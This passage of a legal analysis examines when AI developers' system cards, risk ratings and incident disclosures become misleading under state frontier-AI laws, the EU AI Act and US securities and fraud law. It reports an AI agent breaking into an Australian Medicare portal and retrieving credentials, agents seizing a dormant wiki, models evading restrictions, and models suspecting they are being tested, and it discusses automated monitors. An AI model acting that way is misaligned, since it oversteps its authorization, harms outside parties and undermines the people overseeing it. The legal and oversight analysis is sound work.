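Section 1001 can apply to voluntary dealings with officials. In late September 2026, the leaders of several AI companies met President Trump and signed a voluntary accord that commits them to "robust internal controls", according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. A company does not violate Section 1001 by breaking such a promise, but an employee might violate it by knowingly lying to an official who asks about the controls as part of the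 government's work.

### Could Washington override the states?

In 2025 Trump signed an executive order aimed at blocking state AI safety laws. It required the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. The order can't repeal SB 53 by itself, because only Congress, a court or a valid federal regulation can displace a state statute. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Attorney General Bonta has opposed three federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

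The state laws allow federal rules to replace some of their requirements. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1422*, the state can let developers follow an equivalent federal rule on incident reports instead of its own. That option covers only incident reports, so a developer that used it would still have to obey the ban on misleading statements. California has a similar arrangement. In Illinois, a federal rule could replace more of the state's law, but only if it also requires equivalent audits.

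Complying with a frontier law does not protect a developer from other claims. The New York Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026) adds the Act's duties to those in existing law and leaves other remedies intact, and Illinois's law does the same. An honest and reasonable statement could still violate a consumer statute that has no exception for such statements.

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 but argued in August 2026, after the Hugging Face hack, that the law should go further, according to Fortune (2026). An expert quoted in the article suspected that stricter rules would also help OpenAI by hindering its competitors.

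### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

An early dispute over SB 53 concerned how OpenAI had read its own framework. In February 2026 the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and its first to reach the framework's "high" category for cybersecurity risk. A watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing it without the safeguards the framework required at that level. These safeguards are meant to prevent a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

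According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI replied that it needed the extra safeguards only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the wording in the safety report it published with the model. It believed that Codex lacked this autonomy, based on indirect tests and its own experts' judgment, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure the autonomy.

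The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already had the world's best results on tests of completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, said the wording "doesn't look ambiguous".

Under SB 53, the state could bring two separate claims over this dispute. One is that OpenAI failed to comply with its framework, and the good-faith exception would not apply to that claim. If a court agreed with the Midas Project about what the framework meant, OpenAI would have violated the statute even if its own reading was sincere and sensible. OpenAI wrote the framework, and the law allowed it to change the framework if it published the new version and a justification within 30 days. Those facts would weaken any objection that it is unfair to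 penalize a company for breaking an unclear rule.

The state could also claim that OpenAI misled the public by saying it was "confident in our compliance". The exception would apply to this claim. The safety report is good evidence that OpenAI held this reading when it released the model, which is what mattered in *SuperValu*. OpenAI would also need to show that the reading was reasonable. Its admission that the wording was ambiguous helps, since sensible people can disagree about an ambiguous rule, but it also makes OpenAI's stated confidence harder to defend. OpenAI would still have to justify its conclusion about autonomy.

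The first claim seems stronger than the second, because a developer that explains how it reads its own rules is unlikely to deceive anybody about them but may still have broken them.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. Bonta's November lawsuit against OpenAI concerned the Hugging Face hack, and the Los Angeles Times and CBS News accounts of it mention no claim about Codex.

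### The worked case under the frontier laws

Suppose the company in the worked case is a large developer. Its claim of "no meaningful uplift" in dangerous biology is a statement about catastrophic risk, so SB 53 applies. The signatories may have believed the claim, but they did not open the annex containing the test result above the company's threshold. A careful developer reads the results before it tells the public what its tests found. Unless somebody competent had checked the annex for the signatories, the exception probably would not protect the company.

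The signatories knew about the weaker tools, but they might honestly have thought the difference too small to mention. That belief was probably reasonable if the difference was small. The 18% figure and the written objection are harder because others in the company knew about them but the signatories did not. A court would first have to decide whether "the circumstances" include everything in the company's files.

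Under New York's Act as signed, the state would have had to prove that the company knew the card was misleading. The weaker tools come closest to providing that proof. The state would also have had to show that the card was a document the Act covers, or at least a statement about one.

If the Commission asked for every biology test result and the company sent only the card, the EU's rules would matter because the answer would be incomplete. The testers knew there had been a fifth run above the threshold, so the company could hardly claim that it was unaware of the gap. After *Deutsche Wohnen*, it wouldn't matter that senior staff had not read the annex. If the company sent the same card to a US federal agency, prosecutors would have to find a person who knew that it was false and that lying was illegal. The four facts don't show that the signatories knew either of these things.

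| Law | State of mind | Omissions | Maximum penalty | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | None to break the ban, but honest and reasonable statements are exempt | Covered if they make a statement misleading or leave out required contents | $1 million per violation, large developers only | Attorney General |
| New York RAISE Act, as signed | Knowledge | Covered by name if materially misleading | $10 million for a first violation | Attorney General |
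| New York RAISE Act, as amended | As in California | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation, large developers only | Attorney General |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation, large developers only | Attorney General |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Intent or negligence | "Incomplete" information covered by name | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |
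| 18 U.S.C. 1001 | Knowledge that the statement is false and the conduct unlawful | Concealment covered if there was a duty to disclose | Normally five years in prison, plus a fine | Federal prosecutors |

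## Opinions, forecasts and uncertain test results

Much of a system card is judgment. A court can check whether a developer ran five tests, but "the risk is low" is an opinion, which can turn out to be wrong without having been a lie. Developers would stop publishing opinions if every mistaken one were actionable, but if none were, they could shield almost any claim from liability by adding "we believe." American courts have taken a middle position, mostly in cases brought by investors.

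### Three ways an opinion can be actionable

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, which provided pharmacy services to nursing home residents, told investors in a registration statement that it believed its contracts with drug manufacturers were legal. The federal government later sued Omnicare, alleging that it took kickbacks from those manufacturers. Pension funds that had bought Omnicare's shares sued under section 11, which covers even innocent misstatements, and expressly said they were not alleging fraud. The Court therefore had to decide when a sincere opinion is untrue or misleading.

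An opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it proves wrong. The Court imagined a chief executive who says that her company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market, unaware that a competitor has just released a better one. Her statement is false. If she had said "I believe our televisions have the highest resolution on the market," her statement would have been true, because she believed it and her words admitted she might be mistaken.

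Anyone who gives an opinion also asserts that they hold it, so the statement is false if they don't believe it. An opinion can also contain a false statement of fact. If an executive says she believes her company's televisions are the best because they use a patented technology that competitors lack, and they use no such technology, the company can be liable even if she was sincere.

The third way is to omit facts about the basis for the opinion, and it matters most for system cards. An investor who reads "we believe our conduct is lawful" expects the company to have made a meaningful legal inquiry. The sentence could mislead her if the company never consulted a lawyer, or if its lawyers had advised the opposite. She also expects an opinion that "fairly aligns with the information in the issuer's possession at the time". To win, she must identify particular facts about what the company knew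 or how it investigated, and show that leaving them out made the opinion misleading.

But a company need not disclose every fact that counts against its opinion, because readers understand that people weigh conflicting evidence. If six senior lawyers approve a practice and one junior colleague doubts it, the company can say it believes the practice is legal without mentioning the doubt, even if the junior lawyer turns out to be right. The pension funds alleged a stronger fact, that one of Omnicare's attorneys had warned that a contract carried "a heightened risk" of liability. The Supreme Court sent the case back so that the lower courts could consider the warning, along with the attorney's status and expertise and the caveats Omnicare had given investors.

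The more specific an opinion is, the more checking it implies the speaker has done. The Court thought that "I believe we have 1.3 million TVs in our warehouse" suggests a more careful check than "I believe we have enough supply". By the same logic, a developer's estimate that uplift is 1.2 times implies more careful measurement than a statement that uplift is small.

Justice Scalia thought the majority read too much into opinions, because people who rely on an expert also trust the expert to decide how much investigation is enough. On his view, a developer that sincerely thought five short tests were adequate could call the risk low without misleading anyone. The majority asked instead what a reasonable investor would expect. One reason was that a company knows things about its business that investors can't find out, which is especially true of AI developers.

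*Omnicare* concerned section 11, but the Court drew on the common law of misrepresentation. The Ninth Circuit applied the same tests to Rule 10b-5 in *City of Dearborn Heights v. Align Technology* (2017). These tests determine only whether an opinion is false or misleading. An investor suing under Rule 10b-5 must also prove scienter.

### Forecasts and vague praise

Congress gave forecasts extra protection in 1995. Under title 15, section 78u-5 of the U.S. Code, investors can't win a private suit over a forward-looking statement if the company identified it as one and added "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could make actual results differ from it. They also lose if they can't prove that the executive who made or approved the statement actually knew it was false or misleading. Recklessness is not enough, so an executive who recklessly ignored a bad report has more protection for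 a forecast than for a statement about the present.

A company needs only one of these defences. Some courts have read the statute literally, so that it protects a company that gives "meaningful" warnings even if its chief executive knew the forecast was false. Horwich's *Cleaning the Murky Safe Harbor for Forward-Looking Statements* is about whether actual knowledge should defeat the warnings defence. An investor could still argue that a warning isn't "meaningful" if it describes an event as a possibility when the company knows it has already happened, as Facebook allegedly did.

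The protection covers only companies that must file regular reports with the SEC. Anthropic now must, but OpenAI probably doesn't have to yet. The protection doesn't bind the SEC, and it doesn't apply to consumer claims or to statements made in connection with an initial public offering (IPO). For IPO statements, Anthropic would have to rely on "bespeaks caution," an older, judge-made doctrine under which adequate warnings can stop a forecast from being misleading. Every federal circuit recognizes the doctrine in some form, according to the law firm Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024).

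Most of the important statements in a system card are not forecasts. The statutory definition covers financial projections, management's plans for future operations, future economic performance and the assumptions behind them. "Testing found no meaningful uplift" is about the past, so no warning about the future can protect it. "The risk is low" is harder to classify, since a risk concerns future harm, but the definition doesn't obviously include the chance that a customer will misuse a product. Dario Amodei's pledge to pace Anthropic's training and deployment is clearly about future operations. But he made it on the first day of trading, so a court might decide that he made it in connection with the offering and that the statute doesn't protect it.

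Courts also disregard puffery, which is praise too vague for a reasonable reader to rely on. Developers mix it with claims that a court could check. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic wrote that the model had undergone "rigorous" training after the initial stage, a quality nobody can measure. It also reported that the model tried to get around restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, and a court could compare that figure with Anthropic's logs. "Our most aligned model to date" might be puffery by itself, but Anthropic tied it to scores on an automated audit, which makes it a factual claim about those scores.

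### What a risk rating implies

In July 2026, Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Claude Opus 5 as "very low". It based this mostly on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, an earlier model with the same rating. Opus 5 was no more capable overall, and testing had shown no new worrying traits. Two months later, Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Opus 5.5 as "low". Readers could not tell from the change in rating alone whether Anthropic thought the new model was more dangerous or had become less sure of its evidence.

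Anthropic had already used "very low" for a range of risk levels. In June, it gave Claude Sonnet 5 that rating but added that the risk was higher than for previous Sonnet models. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic's fuller rating for Opus 5 was "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview". The executive summary of the Opus 5 card omits that comparison, so someone who read only the summary would not learn that the risk had risen.

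A risk rating can also mislead when it is quoted without its scope. In a separate report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic described the risk of harm caused largely by the model's own actions as "very low but not negligible". The report clearly excluded threats in which people deliberately cause harm. A salesperson who quoted the rating as if it covered the model's overall safety would be telling a half-truth.

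OpenAI changed its wording about GPT-6 Astra as it gathered evidence. On 7 August 2026, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI based that statement on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cited "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the threshold.

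By 1 September, OpenAI believed that Astra met its Critical threshold. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the additional evidence, which included a test on 20 recently disclosed software flaws in which Astra found and used two previously unknown ones. In expert-led assessments, Astra also built working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. On 3 September, OpenAI said without qualification that Astra "meets our Critical threshold".

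A developer that had never tested its model could truthfully say that it "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability. But readers would assume that it had run tests, found something worrying and was still undecided, so the phrase would also mislead them if staff were already convinced. OpenAI's public statements are consistent with growing confidence, though internal messages from early August would be better evidence of what its staff believed.

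The table shows what readers could reasonably expect behind each phrase.

| Phrase | Expected basis | What could make it misleading |
|---|---|---|
| "Very low" | A serious search for contrary evidence that found little | Staff thought the evidence too thin to distinguish "very low" from "low" |
| "Low" | Evidence that harm is possible but unlikely | Staff left out a result that points to substantial danger |
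| "Low given our current mitigations" | Tests of the safeguards as well as the model | Nobody tested the safeguards, or they failed |
| "Cannot rule out" | Some evidence of the ability, but no conclusion | Staff had no evidence, or already believed the model had the ability |
| "We believe it meets the threshold" | Tests that the developer finds convincing | Staff had serious doubts about the tests |

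Under Supreme Court precedent, companies can fairly easily avoid liability for an opinion by explaining its basis or making clear how tentative it is. Anthropic did both when discussing biological and chemical weapons. It said it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model can significantly help someone with basic training make a known weapon, and that it therefore treats Opus 5 as if it can. It also disclosed that it may skip uplift experiments for models that don't advance the frontier.

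### A trial with an uncertain result

A developer can easily misreport an uncertain test result even if every number is correct. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether AI models help beginners do laboratory work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked without teachers on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless substitutes for anything dangerous. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use leading models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

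The team's preregistered main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the people who had models (5.2%) did so, compared with five of those who had only the internet (6.6%). One more success in the first group would have made the rates almost equal. The ratio of the first rate to the second was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data were compatible with models cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

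The team had expected about 40% of people to succeed with models and 19% without them. Because so few people succeeded, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If models doubled the odds of success, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial like this would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

Hong and colleagues then pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model they had not planned in advance. They estimated that people with AI models would succeed about 1.4 times as often at a typical task as people without them (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of any benefit. People with AI models also progressed further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. 68.8% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, but that difference was statistically significant only among the 128 participants who attended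 at least 35 of the 39 sessions.

A developer could summarize these results in several ways.

| Summary | Assessment |
|---|---|
| "Models did not significantly increase completion of the core tasks, but few people finished and the trial could have missed a large benefit." | Fair |
| "A randomized trial found no uplift." | Half-truth, because it omits the trial's low chance of detecting uplift and the pooled estimate |
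| "Beginners did worse with AI." | Half-truth, because the gap was four successes against five |
| "AI makes beginners 1.4 times as successful." | Half-truth, because it omits the wide interval and the fact that the analysis was unplanned |
| "AI significantly improved cell culture." | Half-truth, because the result was not significant when the team counted everyone |
| "An unplanned analysis suggested a benefit of about 1.4 times per task, but the data also fit no benefit, or one of up to 2.6 times." | Fair |

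A developer could also report the trial accurately and still mislead people by using it to support the wrong claim. The participants with models used ones from mid-2025, and 40% of them never uploaded an image for analysis. The team warned that its results may not be suitable for estimating the worst case. A developer that cited the trial in the card for a model released in late 2026 would have to mention the age of the models tested, or readers might assume that the results applied to the new model.

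The phrase "no meaningful uplift" is also unclear because, as the researchers noted, experts disagree about how much help to a novice is meaningful. A 1.4-fold benefit might seem trivial to one biologist and alarming to another. If the developer gives the figure, readers can judge for themselves whether the benefit is meaningful.

### When experts disagree

A statistician who emphasizes planned analyses might lead with the 5.2% and 6.6%, another might prefer the pooled estimate because it uses more of the data, and neither would be lying. A developer should be free to choose either approach, but not to try both and publish only the more reassuring result. Registering the analysis in advance makes such selection easier to spot. Hong and colleagues disclosed that they had lowered the threshold for success in the virus task after the study ended, but before they learned who had been in which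 group.

Experts also disagree about what a model's failure in a test means. Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5 less capable than Claude Mythos 5 at helping to develop novel biological weapons. Mowshowitz was unconvinced by Anthropic's explanation of the model's failures in some experiments, such as sitting idle for eight hours during a 24-hour study. He argued that a smart user would not have let that happen, and that what matters is what such a user could get out of the model. His criticism of the method is reasonable, but it doesn't show that Anthropic deceived anyone, particularly since Anthropic had given the reasons he was criticizing.

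Judges have good reason to stay out of scientific disputes, because they aren't scientists and a lawsuit could punish a company for taking the losing side in an honest debate. In *ONY v. Cornerstone Therapeutics* (2013), the manufacturer of a lung drug for premature babies sued a rival over a journal article that compared their products. The Second Circuit held that the article's conclusions were not false advertising, because scientists legitimately disagreed about the subject and the manufacturer had not shown that the data were fraudulent or inaccurately described.

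The Second Circuit applied *Omnicare* in *Tongue v. Sanofi* (2016). Sanofi had expressed optimism about the approval of a multiple sclerosis drug without disclosing that the Food and Drug Administration had criticized the design of its trials. The court upheld the dismissal of the investors' claims, partly because they were sophisticated enough to know that regulators and drug companies discuss such problems. The Ninth Circuit, however, allowed investors' claims to proceed against Arena Pharmaceuticals, which had not told them about a regulator's concern about its animal studies.

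These decisions protect a developer's conclusions much better than they protect hidden results. A court can find that a developer left out a bad test run without deciding whether the run was a fluke. A developer that discloses the run and argues that it was a fluke should usually be safe, and would have a good case for the good-faith exception in the state frontier laws. *Tongue* is also less useful to a developer whose readers are small businesses, since few small businesses know what testers and developers argue about.

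### "The risk is low" in the worked case

The company in the worked case wrote that the risk was low without adding "we believe". A court would probably still treat this as an opinion, because nobody can directly measure the chance that someone will use a model to make a biological weapon. But if the company's frontier framework defined "low" as having no test run scoring above the threshold, calling the risk low would be a false statement of fact.

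Nothing suggests that the signatories doubted their opinion. An email in which one of them called the risk "moderate" would suggest otherwise and help to prove scienter. Whatever the signatories believed about the overall risk, the card may misstate a fact if readers would take "no meaningful uplift" to mean that no run had crossed the threshold.

A claimant's best argument is probably that the card misleads readers about how the company reached its opinion. Readers would expect the signatories to have read the test results, or to have relied on someone competent who had. The signatories never opened the annex. Unless a qualified colleague had reviewed it for them, this is similar to a company calling its conduct lawful without consulting a lawyer. The weaker tools, which the signatories knew about, also give the opinion less support than readers would expect.

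It is less clear whether the company had to disclose the 18% figure. A model's suspicion that it is being tested is one piece of evidence among many, and *Omnicare* doesn't require a company to disclose every piece. Omitting the figure is easier to defend if the testers checked whether the suspicion had affected the scores.

The employee's objection could resemble either the junior lawyer's doubt or the warning from Omnicare's attorney. If one tester out of 30 thought the risk was medium, the company could leave that out. If the person who ran the biology tests wrote that the bad run invalidated the conclusion, leaving it out would probably make the rating misleading. The signatories never saw the objection, so the company would argue that its opinion fairly matched what it knew. The success of that argument depends on whether a company counts as knowing what one of its employees has put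 in writing.

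## Whose knowledge counts as the company's, and from when

A company can publish a misleading system card without any one person having lied. For example, a tester may know that a run went badly but never read the final text, while the executive who signs the card never hears about the run. Together they know enough to see that the card is misleading, but neither does alone.

A company knows things only through people, so a court has to decide whose knowledge counts as the company's. This hardly matters in a consumer case, but it matters a great deal for fraud and for any law that penalizes only knowing violations. Schreiber, Karron and Puri (2010), in *Whose Mind Is It Anyway*, called the question "incompletely resolved" in securities law, and federal appeals courts still disagree about it.

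The general law of agency favours claimants. Under section 5.03 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a company has notice of a fact that an employee knows if the fact is material to the employee's job, even if the employee tells nobody. That rule works well enough for contracts and negligence, but fraud requires a guilty state of mind. If one employee makes a false statement believing it to be true, and another knows the truth but not about the statement, the company doesn't obviously have that state of mind.

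### The people behind the statement

In *Southland v. INSpire* (2004), investors accused a company that sold software to insurers of hiding problems with its products. The Fifth Circuit held that a court should consider only the state of mind of the officials who made a disputed statement, ordered or approved it, or supplied information or wording for it.

The case for this rule is that fraud is a wrong done by a person. If nobody meant to mislead or recklessly risked misleading, then calling the company a fraud punishes it for poor communication. The objection is that a company can protect itself by keeping the people who know things away from the people who make announcements. A chief executive who knows the truth could let the press office publish a falsehood without taking part.

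In *Jackson v. Abernathy* (2020), an investor alleged that the companies that sold a surgical gown had praised its protection against infection while several employees knew it had failed quality tests. The Second Circuit ruled for the companies because the investor had not connected those employees to the public statements. A developer whose testers have no part in writing the card could make the same argument.

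Most testers, however, have a part in the disclosure. If a tester writes "no meaningful uplift" knowing that it will mislead readers, that knowledge counts as the company's even under *Southland*, because the tester supplied the wording. In a 2014 securities fraud case against Omnicare, separate from the one about its legal opinions, the Sixth Circuit also counted the state of mind of directors and senior managers who recklessly disregarded or tolerated a misstatement after the company made it, which covers a chief executive who tolerated it by staying silent.

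### An inference that somebody senior knew

Investors usually can't find out who approved a statement until the court lets them see the company's files. In *Makor Issues & Rights, Ltd. v. Tellabs Inc.* (2008), Judge Posner accepted that they need not always name the person. He imagined General Motors announcing that it had sold a million SUVs in a year when it had sold none. Somebody who approved that announcement must have known it was false. Tellabs, which made equipment for fibre-optic networks, had allegedly told investors that demand for its main product was strong when it was collapsing. The court found it hard to believe that no senior manager involved in those statements knew they were false.

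Posner was wary of going further because a junior employee might make a mistake and a careless executive might repeat it. The company would then appear to have committed a fraud that none of its staff intended.

In *Teamsters Local 445 Freight Division Pension Fund v. Dynex Capital Inc*, also from 2008, the Second Circuit accepted that investors can sometimes plead a company's scienter without pleading any particular individual's. But the investors in that case had alleged only that the company held raw data about bad loans, not that anyone had compiled the data into a report that contradicted the company's statements. The court ruled against them but let them revise their complaint.

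This approach helps outsiders only when the truth was too important for senior staff to miss. If a developer announced that its flagship model had not reached the most dangerous level in its own framework, and every test showed that it had, a court could reasonably infer that somebody senior knew. It could not easily infer this from one figure in a spreadsheet. Hindsight can also mislead a court, because a result can look impossible to miss once a disaster has made it famous.

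### The sum of what employees know

The broadest rule treats a company as knowing everything its employees know between them. It comes from a criminal case about banks' duty to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. According to LexPlug's *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A*, a customer, James McDonough, made 31 large withdrawals between May 1983 and July 1984, each time using several cheques for less than $10,000 apiece. The trial judge told the jury to add together what all the bank's employees knew, so if one knew about the withdrawals and another knew the reporting rule, the bank knew both. The First Circuit upheld the conviction in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), reasoning that companies divide knowledge among their staff and should not escape their duties by doing so.

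That reasoning is persuasive for a duty to report. The bank's offence was failing to act on information it had, and a company that profits from dividing up its work can fairly be expected to combine what its employees know. The reasoning is much less persuasive for lying, because several thousand employees at a developer will hold thousands of conflicting beliefs about its models. If the developer "knew" everything they believed, almost any confident statement it made would contradict something it knew. Even in the bank's case, the jury also had to find wilfulness, which it could infer from "flagrant organizational indifference" to the law.

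Courts have applied the doctrine only "sporadically", according to the law firm Covington's *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (2026). In 2010 the D.C. Circuit refused to apply it under the False Claims Act. The contractor SAIC had assured the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that it had no conflicts of interest, although some of its staff knew about business relationships that could create one. The court overturned the False Claims Act verdict because the jury could have combined what different employees knew, even if none of them knew enough to recognize a false claim.

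### Information that nobody has read

All of these rules assume that at least one person knows the fact. AI developers also store enormous numbers of logs and transcripts that nobody has read. In August 2026 OpenAI was reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. If a person spent one minute on each of a billion runs, the work would take

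1,000,000,000 ÷ 60 ≈ 16.7 million hours,

or more than 8,000 working years. It would be absurd to say that a developer knows everything on its servers, and *Dynex* supports developers on this point.

But a developer can search its records without reading them all. OpenAI now spends more than $500,000 a day reviewing data about attacks by its agents, according to The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* (2026). That cost is a good argument against requiring developers to review every run in full, but it does little to excuse a developer that never took a sample, since a small sample is very cheap.

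Missing an automated alert is harder to excuse than missing a log entry, because alerts are designed to attract attention. An engineer who reads an alert knows about the event it describes. Staff who have muted the channel because of too many false alarms don't know about the event, but they know they have stopped looking. Whether that is careless or reckless depends on what the alerts were for. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the Medicare breach and paged staff for urgent review. This should make the company safer, and it will also record the minute when somebody received the warning.

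### Findings made by an AI agent

Suppose a developer uses an AI agent to read test transcripts. The agent reports in writing that the model suspected it was being tested in 18% of them, and nobody opens the report. American law has no settled rule on whether the developer knows the figure. The Restatement (Third) of Agency treats a computer program as a tool that cannot be an agent in the legal sense. On that view, the ordinary rule about employees' knowledge does not apply, and the report has the same status as any other unread document.

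A Singapore case, *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), offers some guidance. A fault on a currency exchange led a trading program to sell ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market price. The exchange cancelled the trades, and its defence depended partly on whether the trader knew that the other side had made a mistake. No human knew about the trades when they went through, so the Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer had known when he wrote the program, because the program simply followed his instructions. Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. His approach suits modern AI agents better, since nobody who builds one knows in advance what it will find.

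The law professor Mihailis Diamantis argued in *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020) that the law should sometimes treat companies as knowing what is on their servers and intending what their automated systems decide. Otherwise companies could escape liability by giving employees' work to algorithms. This concern is serious for AI developers because they increasingly use models to grade and monitor other models.

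Automated monitors are often wrong. Suppose a monitor checks a million transcripts, of which 100 show real misconduct. It catches 90 of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, about 10,000. Fewer than one flag in a hundred is then correct, so it would be strange to say that the developer "knew" of misconduct every time the monitor flagged a transcript. A court could more sensibly treat an AI agent's finding as information available to staff, and ask whether a careful developer would have had somebody check it. A developer that sent bad news only to an AI agent so that no person would see it would risk being found wilfully blind.

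### When a company discovers an incident

SB 53 does not define the discovery that starts California's 15-day reporting period, but courts can look to other laws for some help. Under the federal rules on health records, an organization discovers a breach on the first day that any of its workforce members or agents, except the person responsible, knows of it or would have known with reasonable diligence. In *Merck v. Reynolds* (2010), the U.S. Supreme Court read "discovery" in the time limit for securities fraud suits to include what a reasonably diligent investor would have discovered. A developer would argue that this reading does not apply to SB 53, because the Court relied on the word's long history in time limits for lawsuits and California's legislature could have written "should have discovered".

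It is also unclear whose discovery counts. *Meridian Global Funds v Securities Commission* (1995), a Privy Council case from New Zealand, is a good guide. Investors had to disclose large shareholdings in public companies as soon as they knew about them. Two managers at an investment company bought such a holding without the board's knowledge. Lord Hoffmann held that the company knew when its chief investment officer knew. The law was meant to produce quick disclosure, and counting only the board's knowledge would reward boards that paid little attention. By the same reasoning, an AI developer discovers an incident when the staff responsible for investigating incidents recognize it, even if they have not told an executive.

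### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an internal model to research Australian government spending on medicines for skin conditions. The model had trouble finding the answer and broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance system.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The model gains access to non-public files |
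| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability and takes the portal offline |
| 16 September | OpenAI publishes its disclosure framework and six incident reports, none about Medicare |
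| 28 September | OpenAI apologizes publicly |

The 84 days between the break-in and the email include two different delays. For about 55 days, OpenAI had records of the breach but apparently nobody had recognized it. A claim about that period would have to rest on negligence or constructive knowledge. For the next 29 days, at least some of the security team knew. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed this delay to "validating and investigating the facts". That would justify some delay, but OpenAI could have warned the agency while it investigated. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told an Australian inquiry that it is better to inform people "even with partial information".

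The breach was probably too minor to count as a critical safety incident under California's SB 53. If the law's 15-day deadline had applied, and the breach counted as discovered when the security team recognized it, the deadline would have expired by 27 August. If discovery had required a senior executive to know, the deadline could have been later, and outsiders could not easily have checked the date.

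OpenAI's account of the breach also changed. Its security team wrote in the September email that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. Australian officials repeated this in a ministerial briefing on 18 September. Ten days later, OpenAI apologized in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and IT-Online reports that its statement listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved.

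The email may have been true when OpenAI sent it, if the review found the credentials afterwards. The later discovery would not then make an honest email fraudulent, but any duty to correct or update it would depend on when OpenAI learned the new fact. If an engineer had already found the credentials by 10 September and the person writing the email didn't know, a court would have to choose between the same rival rules. OpenAI would be protected under *Southland* unless the engineer had helped with the email, but not under a rule that adds up employees' knowledge.

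### OpenAI's disclosure framework

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* sets out how the company will track, investigate and disclose cases where a model acts against its instructions or intended goals. Any employee can flag an incident, and the safety and alignment teams then decide whether to publish it, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, but complex cases have no fixed deadline.

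According to Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email*, incidents that affect outsiders go on this "Slow Track", which could explain why the Medicare breach was not among the first six reports. OpenAI promises an initial notice of such cases "as soon as possible". It is sensible for security not to publicize a flaw before the victim has fixed it, but outsiders most need a deadline in these cases, at least for a private warning to the victim.

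A claimant might say that publishing six reports without mentioning Medicare was a half-truth. OpenAI has a fairly good answer because, according to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*, it cautioned that the reports were not a comprehensive account of known cases. NDTV also describes an earlier episode in which OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki. Reuters had reported that OpenAI officials knew about the takeover and chose not to disclose it. OpenAI said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. A claimant would not need a theory of collective knowledge in that case, since the people who made the decision knew what had happened, and the dispute would be about whether they had to disclose it.

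The framework could make attribution easier in future. Each flag should show who knew about an incident and when, and an executive who receives the investigators' summary can't claim that only the engineers knew.

### Getting bad news to the people who sign

Congress addressed the same problem in corporate accounting after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (2002) requires a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify that they have read each annual and quarterly report and that, based on their knowledge, it contains no materially misleading statement. They must also certify that they have set up and evaluated controls to make sure that material information reaches them from others in the company.

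The words "based on their knowledge" would by themselves make the certification easy to evade, but the promise about controls makes ignorance risky. In 2019 a journalist told First American, a title insurance company, that its website exposed customers' documents. The executives issued public statements without knowing that the company's security staff had found the flaw months earlier and not fixed it. The SEC charged the company with failing to maintain adequate disclosure controls, and First American paid $487,616 in 2021. The SEC did not accuse the executives of lying.

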